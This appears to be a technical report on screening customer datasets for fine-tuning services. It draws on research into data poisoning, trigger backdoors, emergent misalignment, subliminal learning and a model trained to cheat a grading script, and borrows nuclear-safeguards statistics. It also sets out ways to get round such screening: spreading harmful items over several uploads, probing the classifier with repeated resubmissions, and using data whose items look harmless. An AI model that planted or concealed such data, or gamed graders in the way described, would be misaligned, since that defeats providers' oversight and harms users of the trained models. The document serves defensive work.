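An error in the assumed false-flag rate changes the result much more. Suppose one more submission in every 100 is harmless but covers a subject, such as poisons or abuse, on which the classifier wrongly flags 2 percent of items. Such a dataset has a 0.090 probability of getting 20 flags, almost the same as the 0.087 for a harmful one. The probability that a dataset with 20 flags is harmful then falls from 99.97 percent to 49 percent.

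The service can't solve this by measuring how much flag counts vary. If the counts varied only by chance, their variance would be about equal to their average. In the example with one harmful dataset in 100 and a constant false-flag rate, the variance is 1.6 times the average. In the earlier example of clustered errors, where one customer in ten has a false-flag rate of 0.032 and the rest have 0.002, the variance is 17 times the average even though no item is harmful. A large variance shows that datasets differ, but they may differ only in subject.

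Göb and colleagues suggest estimating the variation between lots from accumulated inspection records. A fine-tuning service that did this with flag counts alone could easily mistake differences in subject matter for differences in harm. To avoid this, it would need people to read a sample of past flags and record which were correct.

An appendix to the auditing study by Egler and colleagues shows that a moderation filter can flag ordinary items and miss all the hostile ones. They ran their training data through OpenAI's public Moderation API, which flagged 10.75 percent of HelpSteer, an ordinary collection of prompts and answers for making models more helpful. The one flagged item they print is a rambling passage that asks what death is. They had also built a hostile dataset from 990 HelpSteer items and hostile items that made up 1 percent of the total. The API flagged none of the hostile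 items.

At that rate the hostile dataset would draw about 106 flags, all on HelpSteer items. A limit of ten flags would reject it, but would also reject 1,000 items of plain HelpSteer, which would draw about 108, so the rejection would not show that the limit detects hostile data. The hostile dataset would draw slightly fewer flags because its hostile items replaced a few HelpSteer items that might have been flagged. Filtering would remove about 106 ordinary items and keep all 10 hostile ones, raising the hostile share from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

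Egler and colleagues trained a model on each dataset through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so the service accepted both. Its private check must have raised fewer flags than the public classifier or allowed a good many. Refused customers on the forums found the reverse, with files that passed the public classifier but failed the private check. The 10.75 percent therefore doesn't measure the private check's false-flag rate, but it does show that a respectable moderation classifier can flag a tenth of an ordinary dataset, more than twenty times the rate in the base example.

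### Harmful data that draws no flags

Davies and colleagues (2025), cited by Egler and colleagues, found that people can carry out harmful training on hosted services with datasets in which each item looks harmless. A classifier that judges items one at a time can't detect this kind of harm, which comes from the items in combination.

In the model, this means that the catch rate d for such items is close to the false-flag rate f. If the two are equal, the number of flags has the same distribution whether a dataset contains 20 harmful items, 500 or none. The probability that the dataset is harmful then stays at the initial 1 percent, whether it gets 5 flags or 20. Whatever the acceptance number, batch rejection refuses only datasets that were flagged by chance or because they cover a sensitive subject, and filtering removes only a random handful of items.

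For the same reason, passing the screen isn't always good evidence that an item is harmless. If the screen catches 90 percent of harmful items, an unflagged item's odds of being harmful fall to about a tenth of what they were before screening, but if it catches almost none, the odds barely change. To find harmful data that the screen rarely catches, a service has to look at the dataset as a whole or question the trained model, as the auditing agent did with partial success.

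Flags are mainly evidence of carelessness, or of harm that nobody tried to hide. They suggest that the unflagged items include similar ones that the classifier happened to miss. They give less reason to suspect that the uploader hid subtler harmful items among the rest, because someone who can write harmful items that no classifier recognises has little reason to include 20 openly harmful ones.

### Telling the submitter from the subject

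A service can often find out which explanation is right by reading a few of the flagged items. The dataset with 20 flags, for example, is about equally likely to be harmful or to be about a sensitive subject. If it is harmful, about 17 of the 20 flags are correct. If a reviewer picks three flagged items at random and finds all three harmless, the probability that the dataset is harmful drops from 49 percent to about 0.2 percent. If even one is harmful, the dataset can't be one of the harmless ones. This check takes a minute or two, but the reviewer must know the subject well enough to distinguish a toxicologist's question from one asked by someone planning a poisoning.

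The customer's history is also useful, because it shows how many flags that customer's subject normally draws. A 2017 post on Michel Baudin's blog, *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, describes a car-parts supplier that has delivered a million units with three defects. The next lot of 1,000 has a 99.6 percent chance of containing none. Baudin treats a defect in that lot as strong evidence that the supplier's process has changed, and recommends inspecting every unit until performance recovers. One defect would be very little evidence of a change if the supplier regularly sent a few.

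A poison-control line whose last ten datasets each drew about 30 flags raises no new concern if the next one does too. If a shop's help-desk questions have always drawn about 5 flags and suddenly draw 20, the shop has probably changed something, perhaps by adding a scraped forum. A new customer has no such history, so the service has to compare the flag count with those of other datasets on the same subject or read the flagged items.

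When a dataset has several sources, such as 200 scraped forum posts and 800 help-desk answers, it helps to check which source the flagged items came from. If all 20 flags fall on forum posts and a reviewer confirms them, the service could refuse all the forum posts and train on the rest, provided the customer has labelled the sources honestly.

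## How much harmful data it takes, and whether removing part of it helps

In the base example, 50 of a dataset's 1,000 items are harmful, and a filter that catches 90 percent of them leaves 5 on average. Whether 5 is few enough depends on how damage grows with the number of harmful items. If each one adds the same amount of damage, filtering prevents 90 percent of it. But if damage appears only above a threshold number of harmful items and then levels off, filtering prevents nearly all of it when the number left is below the threshold, and almost none when the number left is well above it. Something like this threshold pattern has appeared in experiments on several kinds of harm, though the threshold varies widely and sometimes also depends on the harmless items.

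### Ten examples

The best-known result is discouraging for filtering because it took so few harmful examples. Henderson, Qi and colleagues first reported it in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) and summarised it in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024). They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its public fine-tuning service, and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat on 10 explicitly harmful examples each. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Both models then responded to most harmful prompts. They helped with bombs and malware, although the training examples didn't cover those tasks. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had removed a restraint and exposed abilities the models already had, which would explain why 10 examples were enough.

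A customer who tried this today would face the data checks and model tests that OpenAI and Microsoft now run, but Egler and colleagues still trained eight harmful models on OpenAI's service. Henderson and colleagues got a similar loss of safety from 10 to 100 examples that moderation tools did not flag, so removing flagged items would leave nearly all of them in the dataset.

If ten harmful items are enough, the base example's filter is usually adequate for a dataset with 50 harmful items, leaving ten or more about 2.5 percent of the time. With 100 harmful items, it leaves ten or more 55 percent of the time.

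However, the ten examples in the 2023 experiment were not mixed with any harmless data. Five harmful items among 950 help-desk answers could have a smaller effect, and none of the experiments discussed here tested exactly that case. The closest evidence comes from Entesari and Fazlyab's film-review runs, where ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful score by 7.5 points when 5 percent of the examples were harmful and by 19.6 points when half were. A tenth as much harmful data thus did more than a third of the damage, although some of the increase may have come from fine-tuning itself. There may be no completely safe number of harmful items for this kind of damage.

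### Backdoors depend on the count

Adding harmless data does little to weaken a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mixtures of three kinds of item. Each poisoned item contained a harmful question with a trigger phrase, followed by a harmful answer. An equal number of items contained a harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The rest were ordinary instructions and answers. The researchers varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items and ran each setting five times.

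The backdoor's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned items, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. The models otherwise behaved normally. One model, trained on 1,000 items, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that didn't. It still refused 93 percent of the time when the prompt contained a similar phrase instead of the trigger.

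Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, although the attack took more poisoned items than it did with Llama. They couldn't determine why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains models. Their most precise counts come from a harmless version of the experiment, in which the trigger made the model answer in German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 items, the success rate passed 80 percent at between 50 and 90 poisoned items. That is 5 to 9 percent of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

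The number of harmful items needed also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model. In datasets of 1,000 items, the number needed for 80 percent success ranged from 90 at the lowest learning rate tested to 20 at the highest. A service that lets customers choose the learning rate should plan for 20.

Backdoors planted during pretraining followed the same rule. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size, so it became reliable somewhere between 100 and about 250 documents.

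In the base example, the five poisoned items left after filtering are well below the 50 to 90 that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed, and also below 20. But a dataset of 100,000 items with 500 poisoned ones would still contain about 50 poisoned items after filtering. Those 50 could be enough for a working backdoor, but a service that looked at their share of the data would probably dismiss them because it is only 0.05 percent.

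### Training on clean data afterwards

A service could try to undo the effect of harmful data that filtering missed by training further on harmless data. Souly and colleagues tested this in pretraining with Pythia, an open model of 6.9 billion parameters. They gave it a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued with clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and its success rate fell slowly. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into training, but they drew no general rule because they had only three mixtures to compare.

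In another run, they trained Pythia on five batches of poisoned data near the end of its original schedule of 143,000 batches, then completed the schedule with clean data. The backdoor still worked some of the time. The clean training also soon stopped the model from reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which would make the backdoor harder to find by testing similar phrases.

Clean training weakened the backdoor more in the fine-tuning experiments. When all the poisoned items came first, training on 100,000 clean items brought the Llama backdoor's success rate close to zero. But for a customer with a thousand help-desk questions, that would be a hundred times as much training as the job itself.

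Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works much faster. About 100 German questions with English answers reduced the success rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo's German backdoor to below 30 percent. The researchers could choose those examples because they knew what the backdoor did. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found backdoors that survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Success with these small models may therefore not carry over.

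### Bad advice and its share of the data

Training on bad answers in one narrow field can make a model malicious in others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began to give dangerous advice and praise Nazis. They named it *emergent misalignment*. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) measured how much bad data this takes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 items with different proportions of bad ones, then asked each resulting model 44 unrelated questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

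Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the items (1,500) contained subtly wrong health advice, or when 75 percent (4,500) contained insecure code. Both counts are far higher than a backdoor needs. The misalignment score was zero for both kinds of data at 5 percent. Wang and colleagues warn that 25 percent isn't a lower limit, since other researchers have changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

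Because the total was always 6,000, the number of bad items rose together with their share, so the experiment can't separate their effects. For comparison, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 items of bad career advice. One item tells a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. About 45 percent of the trained model's answers to the 44 questions were misaligned. Training on only a random 5 percent of the items, about 295, produced at least as much misalignment, but training on 1 percent did not produce much.

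Wang and colleagues tested a 5 percent mixture with almost the same number of bad items (300), but the model scored zero after training on those and 5,700 good items. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and graders differed, but it suggests that emergent misalignment depends more on the share of bad data, while backdoors depend more on the count.

A plausible reason is that good advice contradicts bad advice. Both answer the same sort of question, so the model can't easily learn to be malicious from the bad items while fitting the good ones. In a backdoor dataset, by contrast, the poisoned items carry a trigger, so clean items without the trigger don't contradict them.

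### Removing some of the bad advice

Paulo and colleagues also retrained the model after removing parts of their dataset. Dropping a random 20 percent of the bad items barely changed the 45 percent misalignment rate. They then used gradients, which show how training on an item would change the model's parameters, to estimate how strongly each item pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Removing the 20 percent of items that pushed hardest lowered the rate to about 40 percent, while removing the 20 percent that pushed least raised it to almost 55 percent.

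Removing the 20 percent of items that WildGuard, an open safety classifier, rated most harmful didn't significantly change the misalignment rate, so its ratings were a poor guide to which items influenced misalignment. A service also can't compile one list of the worst items for all its models, because the most influential items often differed between the models the researchers compared.

Removing nearly all of the harmful data did prevent misalignment. In a dataset that was half good advice and half bad, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly. A model trained only on the 20% of items that WildGuard rated safest, all of which were good advice, showed no misalignment, while a model trained on a random 20% was still misaligned.

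The base example's filter would leave about 590 of the 5,900 bad items, twice as many as it took to misalign OLMo when the training data contained no good advice. Removing nine tenths of that dataset might therefore achieve nothing. In a dataset of 3,000 good and 3,000 bad items, the same filter would leave about 300 bad ones, or 9 percent of the remaining data. Filtering would probably help there, because Wang and colleagues found misalignment from bad health advice at 25 percent, a much higher share.

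Both calculations hold only if the service's classifier flags bad advice. WildGuard rated all the bad career advice as harmful, but a recommendation to skip a training course fits none of the four types of harm in Microsoft's data check.

### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

A misalignment score of zero doesn't prove that a small share of bad data is harmless. Wang and colleagues also examined their models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It was already more active when 5 percent of the data was bad, even though the models gave no misaligned answers in the test.

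*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that such models can misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad part of their training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked it a standard set of questions. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers were misaligned. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text, similar to the insecure code examples. The table shows the share of misaligned answers with that instruction.

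| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Models trained on only 5 percent insecure code also gave some misaligned answers with this instruction. For GPT-4o, reducing the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 percent hardly reduced misalignment.

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20 percent of the training items were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to "How do I make a quick buck?", but 4.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned the maritime industry.

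This complicates the argument that share matters more than count. Good data may have limited the misalignment to certain prompts without removing it. A filter that lowers the share of bad data could then help a model pass a general safety test while leaving it misaligned in the customer's own field. This matters because customers mostly use a fine-tuned model on prompts like those they trained it on.

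Training on good data after the bad data worked better than mixing the two. After further training on 10,000 harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41 percent of the time when the Python instruction was present, though this was still about ten times the rate without the instruction.

### Data in which no item shows the trait

Harmful training data doesn't always contain anything a filter could detect, as Cloud and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2026. In *subliminal learning*, a teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, generates data unrelated to that trait, such as lists of numbers. A student model trained on that data picks up the trait.

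A content filter can't find the trait in such data, because the lists don't mention owls, or contain anything malicious if the teacher is malicious. The base example's filter would flag such items only by chance and leave about 4,975 of 5,000. Stricter rules for what an item may contain don't solve the problem. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) kept only lists in a fixed format and excluded numbers with strong cultural associations, such as 666, but a trait still passed to the student. They also cite Gisler and colleagues, who found content filtering unreliable against this kind of transfer.

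Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and the student must start from the same base model, so number lists from an unrelated model shouldn't have this effect. A customer could still meet this condition by accident, for instance by using an earlier fine-tuned model to write training data for a new copy of the same base. Testing the finished model may not help much either, since a model trained on such lists was the hardest for Egler and colleagues' auditing agent to detect.

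### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Clarke and colleagues used subliminal learning to show that harmless items can make others more dangerous. They instructed a teacher model, the open model Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number lists for prompts in which the user was called Michael. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72.0 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

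The longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, again without clean data, produced German at most 4.0 percent of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate peaked at 58.7 percent when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were.

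The effect requires a trigger, a feature that all the poisoned prompts have and the clean ones lack. When the researchers removed the names from every prompt, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried, including some where the rate had exceeded 90 percent. The clean data must also resemble the poisoned data. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the rate fell to zero.

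The proposed explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the poisoned data, so the student can't learn from that data which of them goes with German. It links German mostly to the number task, and that link has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, so only the name can explain the German.

Clarke and colleagues express this with a ridge regression, a statistical model that penalises large coefficients. If nₚ is the number of poisoned items and n_c the number of clean ones, the share of the teacher's trait that appears in triggered conversations is

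L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n_c)].

Here q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c measure how strongly the penalty discourages the student from linking the trait to the task and to the trigger (this c isn't an acceptance number). The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned items and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 percent. With 100,000 clean items and q = 1, the last term falls from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to 76 percent.

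Replacing most of the poisoned items with clean ones also strengthened a harmful behaviour in one experiment. The poisoned items were answers that cheated on a task's stated criterion, each paired with an instruction that the only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions so that a model will associate the cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. The clean items were the model's own honest answers under an ordinary instruction. Every dataset had 970 items. When all were poisoned, 6.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's answers to general questions were misaligned under the grading-script instruction, compared with 4.3 percent before training. When only 194 items (20 percent) were poisoned, the rate was 15.7 percent under that instruction and 4.5 percent under the ordinary one. Using general instruction data instead of the matching clean items lowered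 the 15.7 percent rate to 9.7 percent, which was still higher than with fully poisoned data.

These results come from small models and data that the researchers built for these experiments. They used a simple image classifier and two open models of about 4 and 8 billion parameters, which they nearly always fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation. The misalignment figures are the highest each run reached during training, so they somewhat overstate how misaligned the finished models were. The regression doesn't explain why one of the models learned German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean data.

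Clarke and colleagues didn't test filtering, and their results don't show that it backfires. They replaced poisoned items with clean ones or added clean ones, whereas a filter only removes items. In their formula, removing poisoned items always lowers L. In the experiment closest to filtering, they kept 100,000 clean lists and varied the number of poisoned ones, and Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor when there were about 500 or more. A filter that caught 90 percent of the 5,000 poisoned lists would therefore leave 500, roughly the number at which the backdoor starts to appear.

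The results undermine the idea that an item is harmless or harmful by itself. The same 5,000 lists had no effect alone but created a backdoor when combined with other data. A service that trained a test model on only the suspicious part of a dataset could therefore wrongly approve the dataset. It would need to train the test model on the whole dataset and use prompts that include the trigger, and it might also have to consider data from the customer's earlier jobs.

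### When filtering is enough

Let K be the smallest number of harmful items that produces the behaviour the service wants to prevent. If the dataset contains M harmful items and the classifier catches each one independently with probability d, the number left after filtering is Binomial(M, 1 − d). Filtering is enough when this number is very unlikely to reach K. An average, M(1 − d), just below K is not enough, because the number left would then reach K about half the time.

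The table applies this condition to three results, using the base example's catch rate of 90 percent. The last column gives the largest number of harmful items a dataset can contain if the chance that at least K of them remain after filtering must be below 5 percent. Where the experiment gave a range, the calculation uses the lower end.

| Behaviour | Harmful items that produced it | Most a dataset can contain |
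|---|---|---|
| Answering most harmful requests (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-Chat) | 10, with no other data | 56 |
| Switching to German after a trigger (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 50 to 90, among up to 100,000 items | about 390 |
| Broad misalignment from bad career advice (OLMo 3 7B) | about 295, with no other data | about 2,700 |

If K is 10, filtering is a reasonable choice for a dataset of 1,000 items with up to 56 harmful ones, and it keeps the harmless items that rejecting the whole dataset would discard.

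The figures in the last column are optimistic. Each experiment shows that a certain number of items was enough to do damage, but fewer might also have done some. The models are old or small, and current ones may need fewer examples. A filter's misses can also cluster, which makes it more likely that many harmful items remain. For emergent misalignment and for the backdoors in *Homeopathic Learning*, K also depends on the harmless data in the same dataset.

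The filter's catch rate, meaning the share of harmful items it removes, matters most. For openly harmful answers, a service can measure this rate by having people label a sample, and can then judge whether the harmful items left after filtering are likely to be too few to do damage. For number lists generated by a misaligned teacher model, or the inoffensive-looking examples that Henderson and colleagues used, the catch rate is close to zero, so nearly all the harmful items remain. Filtering such a dataset is enough only if it had too few harmful items to do damage before filtering.

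## Harmful data spread over several datasets

A batch rule applies to one dataset at a time, so a customer who submits several may stay under the limit with each one, even if together they contain as many harmful items as a dataset the service would refuse. This can happen unintentionally. A shop that retrains its help-desk model every month, for example, uploads a few harmful items each time if it keeps adding posts from the same forum. A hostile customer could produce the same pattern on purpose.

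If the 50 harmful items from the base example are split evenly among ten datasets of 1,000 items, each dataset contains five. With the same classifier and the same limit of ten flags, each dataset passes with probability 0.69. The table gives the average number of harmful items that reach training.

| Rule | All 50 in one dataset | Five in each of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Batch rejection | practically 0 | 34 |
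| Item filtering | 5 | 5 |
| Filter-then-reject | practically 0 | 4 |

Spreading the harmful items over several datasets turns batch rejection from one of the best rules into by far the worst. Filtering is unaffected because it treats each item separately. The filter-then-reject rule still rejects about three of the ten datasets, but nearly all of its protection now comes from the filter.

Batch rejection usually rejects at least one of the ten datasets, since all ten pass only 2.4 percent of the time. But it rejects only the few that exceed the limit. The model still trains on the others in full, and earlier rejections don't affect how the next dataset is screened.

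A service could detect this pattern by adding up the flags across datasets. The customer's ten datasets draw about 95 flags, while ten harmless ones would draw an average of 50, with a standard deviation of 7. A limit of 72 flags per ten datasets would catch this customer more than 99.9 percent of the time and a harmless one about 0.1 percent of the time. With a separate limit for each dataset, a harmless customer has a 13 percent chance of at least one refusal.

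### Whether the damage adds up

Five harmful items in each of ten models are less worrying than 50 in one, but a customer can also train one model on several datasets in turn. If every job starts from the original model, batch rejection produces about seven models trained on five harmful items each, whereas if every job continues from the last, one model is trained on about 34. That is more than three times the number that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023. Souly and colleagues also found that backdoors depend much more on the number of poisoned items than on their share of the data.

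No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have split a fixed number of harmful items across successive fine-tuning jobs, so it's unclear whether ten small batches do as much damage as one large one. Related work gives reasons to worry about repeated fine-tuning in general. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became easier to attack after training on maths problems, film reviews or code, and more so when the data included harmful samples. It treats this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier learning as it learns something new. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that every further round of fine-tuning risks weakening a model's safety, even on harmless data.

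However, training on clean data weakened the backdoors that Souly and colleagues had planted. A harmless fine-tuning job between two harmful ones might therefore weaken a specific trained behaviour while also reducing the model's general tendency to refuse.

Testing the model after each job partly avoids this uncertainty, because the test measures the model's current behavior, whatever combination of datasets produced it. The service has to use a fixed standard, though, because if it checked only for a large decline since the previous job, ten small declines could all pass. OpenAI's check uses preset thresholds, so it doesn't appear to have this weakness.

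Because each job specifies its starting model, a service can also add up the flags from all the datasets used to train one model, which helps it estimate how much harmful data that model was trained on. It can separately add up the flags from all of a customer's datasets. That total is evidence about the customer, even if each dataset was used to train a different model.

### Dividing a nuclear inventory

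Nuclear inspectors have studied almost the same problem. A plant that processes plutonium measures what it has at the start of a period, what comes in, what goes out and what is left at the end. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = starting inventory + receipts − shipments − final inventory.

If nobody has removed anything and all the measurements are perfect, MUF is zero. Real measurements have errors, so the inspector raises an alarm only when MUF exceeds a threshold. When the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of detecting a loss of size M is

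Φ(M/σ − z),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z depends on the false-alarm probability the inspector accepts. With a 5 percent false-alarm probability, z is 1.64, and the inspector has a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 3.3σ.

Monthly inventories give an inspector twelve balances to examine instead of one for the year. In *On Subdividing Material Balances in Time and/or Space* (1981), Avenhaus and Jaech found that if the other side can choose how to spread a loss over the periods, the inspector's best test is still to add up all the balances and ignore the intermediate inventories.

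Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg (1985), in *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material*, set out the derivation. Let m be the list of losses in each period, adding up to M, and let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances of the balances. If the inspector knew m, the most powerful test would give the balances the weights Σ⁻¹m. But the inspector doesn't know it, and has to plan for the pattern that is hardest to detect, which is

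m* = M · Σe / (eᵀΣe),

where e is a column of ones. Putting m* into Σ⁻¹m leaves a constant times e. All the weights are equal, so the best test against the worst pattern is the plain sum. The probability that the sum test detects a loss depends only on the total M, so the other side gains nothing by choosing a different pattern. Neither side can improve its position by changing its choice alone.

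If the periods have equal variances and independent errors, the worst pattern is an even split, as in the example of ten datasets. In that example, flag counts replace the balances. The harmful items add about 45 flags, or 6.3 standard deviations of the total, so the sum test detects them almost every time.

The theorem assumes that the measurement errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and that the inspector knows their covariances. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, add the assumptions that the operator settles the whole plan at the start, that only a fixed critical amount is worth taking, and that the inspector decides at the end because time doesn't matter. Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg also assume that the plant's records have not been falsified.

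Flag totals are close enough to normally distributed when there are 50 or more flags, but screening fine-tuning data differs from accounting for plutonium in two other ways. First, a plant that has lost nothing has an expected balance of zero, whatever it produces, while a harmless customer's expected flag count depends on the false-flag rate for that customer's subject, which the service may not know. Second, plutonium that leaves the plant always leaves a gap in the balance, but a harmful item that the classifier can't recognise adds nothing to any total, so pooling doesn't help to detect it.

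### The price of waiting

A fine-tuning service that waits to test ten datasets together may already have trained and hosted several harmful models by the time it runs the test. Similarly, an inspector who waits for the annual total learns of a January loss in December. Avenhaus and colleagues describe a conflict between detecting a loss with high probability, which favours a late test, and detecting it quickly, which requires interim tests. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* likewise concludes that an inspector can't achieve the most sensitive and the most timely detection at once.

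Avenhaus and Zamir worked out how a rational inspector and operator would behave over two periods if late detection carried a penalty. In one set of numerical solutions, they raised that penalty from 0.05 to 0.6, on a scale where the inspector's loss from an undetected theft is 1. The inspector then halved the threshold for an alarm after the first period, and the operator responded by planning to take 30 percent of the material in that period, down from nearly 50 percent. With this stricter early check, false alarms rose from 15.4 to 19.6 percent, while the probability of missing a theft fell slightly, from 46 to 44 percent.

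A running total that resets is a practical compromise. Burr, Hamada and Skurikhin (2012), in *Development of Pattern Recognition Options for Combining Safeguards Subsystems*, discuss using two such tests side by side, one tuned to sudden losses and the other to slow ones. The method, called Page's test, computes

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

after each new observation xₜ and raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. The constant k lies between the values expected with and without a loss, so S stays near zero in normal times and climbs when something is wrong.

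For the fine-tuning example, k = 7 and h = 12 would work well. Harmless datasets average 5 flags, so S tends to fall back to zero, and false alarms happen less than once in 2,000 datasets on average. With five harmful items in each dataset, S rises by about 2.5 each time and reaches 12 after about five datasets, when the customer has submitted around half of the harmful items. A single dataset with 50 harmful items would set off the alarm immediately.

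Resetting also matters because a long clean history can hide a recent change. Suppose a customer submits 90 harmless datasets and then the ten with harmful items. The extra 45 flags amount to two standard deviations over all 100 datasets, but more than six over the last ten. Burr and colleagues report the same problem in nuclear accounting. When the start of a run of twelve losses was unknown, the cumulative test's detection probability fell from 95 to 75 percent. Page's test reached 79 percent, and a scan test, which looks for the most suspicious stretch of observations, reached 94 percent.

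### Tightening the limit after refusals

Manufacturing inspectors also use past results, but they count rejected lots, not individual defects. The current international standard, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has switching rules that tighten inspection when quality gets worse and relax it when quality stays good. A chart in SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows the same thresholds as the US military standard of 1989. Inspection tightens after two failures within five lots and returns to normal after five passes in a row.

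Under these rules, a service would move the customer in the example to tightened inspection at some point in the ten datasets about 79 percent of the time, and a harmless customer about 0.5 percent of the time. If tightening lowered the limit from ten flags to eight, a dataset with five harmful items would pass 36 percent of the time instead of 69 percent, and a harmless dataset would fail about 7 percent of the time instead of 1.4 percent. But a harmless customer moved to tightened inspection by bad luck would have a 70 percent chance of passing the next five datasets and returning to the normal limit, compared with 0.6 percent for the customer with harmful items.

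These rules detect the pattern less reliably than the pooled count because they record only whether each dataset passed, so a dataset with ten flags counts the same as one with two. However, a service needs to keep only a short list of verdicts to apply them, which even the Azure evaluation's policy of not storing training data would allow.

The standard also allows less inspection for good suppliers. According to its final draft, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), once the ten preceding lots have met the criteria, an inspector may check only two in every five lots, chosen at random, and accept the rest uninspected. This saves money in a factory, but a fine-tuning service would save almost nothing, since its classifier is cheap to run, and some datasets would go unchecked.

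ISO intends its rules for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process, and requires separate treatment where there are several producers or processes. This reasonably describes a shop that uploads help-desk conversations every month, but fits poorly when an account trains a customer-service model one week and a toxicology model the next.

### Submitting the same data again

A factory that resubmits a rejected lot unchanged gets another chance to pass, because the inspector draws a new random sample. Under the NIST plan described earlier, a lot with 10 percent defective items passes 22.3 percent of the time. Given five attempts, it would pass at least once 72 percent of the time. ISO therefore distinguishes *original inspection*, the first inspection of a lot, from the inspection of a failed lot that the producer has sorted or reworked. Under the 1989 military standard,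 only original inspections count in deciding whether to tighten the rules.

A classifier that checks every item should return the same result for the same file each time, so resubmitting it unchanged gains nothing. Resubmitting can help if the classifier behaves inconsistently, as some OpenAI customers have reported, or if the provider updates it between attempts. A service can stop files from passing by chance on a second attempt by recognising identical files and returning the earlier result, unless it has reason to think that result was wrong.

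A customer who changes the file before resubmitting it can learn something about the classifier from each new verdict. Each yes-or-no verdict gives at most one bit of information, so reliably identifying one flagged item among 1,000 takes at least ten attempts. Identifying 50 flagged items among 1,000 would take at least about 280.

The check after training reveals more, because OpenAI reports results for 13 categories, which could convey up to 13 bits. Each attempt requires a full training run, and the cost would normally discourage people from trying repeatedly, but a provider that doesn't charge for failed models bears most of it. The provider could waive the charge for only the first few failures, though this would also penalise honest customers whose harmless data had weakened the model.

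Resubmissions can badly distort a running total. Suppose a harmless dataset about medication draws 20 false flags, and its owner submits it five times while trying to find the problem. A simple count would reach 100 flags, when 25 would be normal. If the service counts each distinct item only once, the total is 20 when 5 would be normal, which is still high but no worse than after the first attempt. This requires keeping a record of flagged items, such as a digital fingerprint of each one, and customers may object to that even if the service deletes the text.

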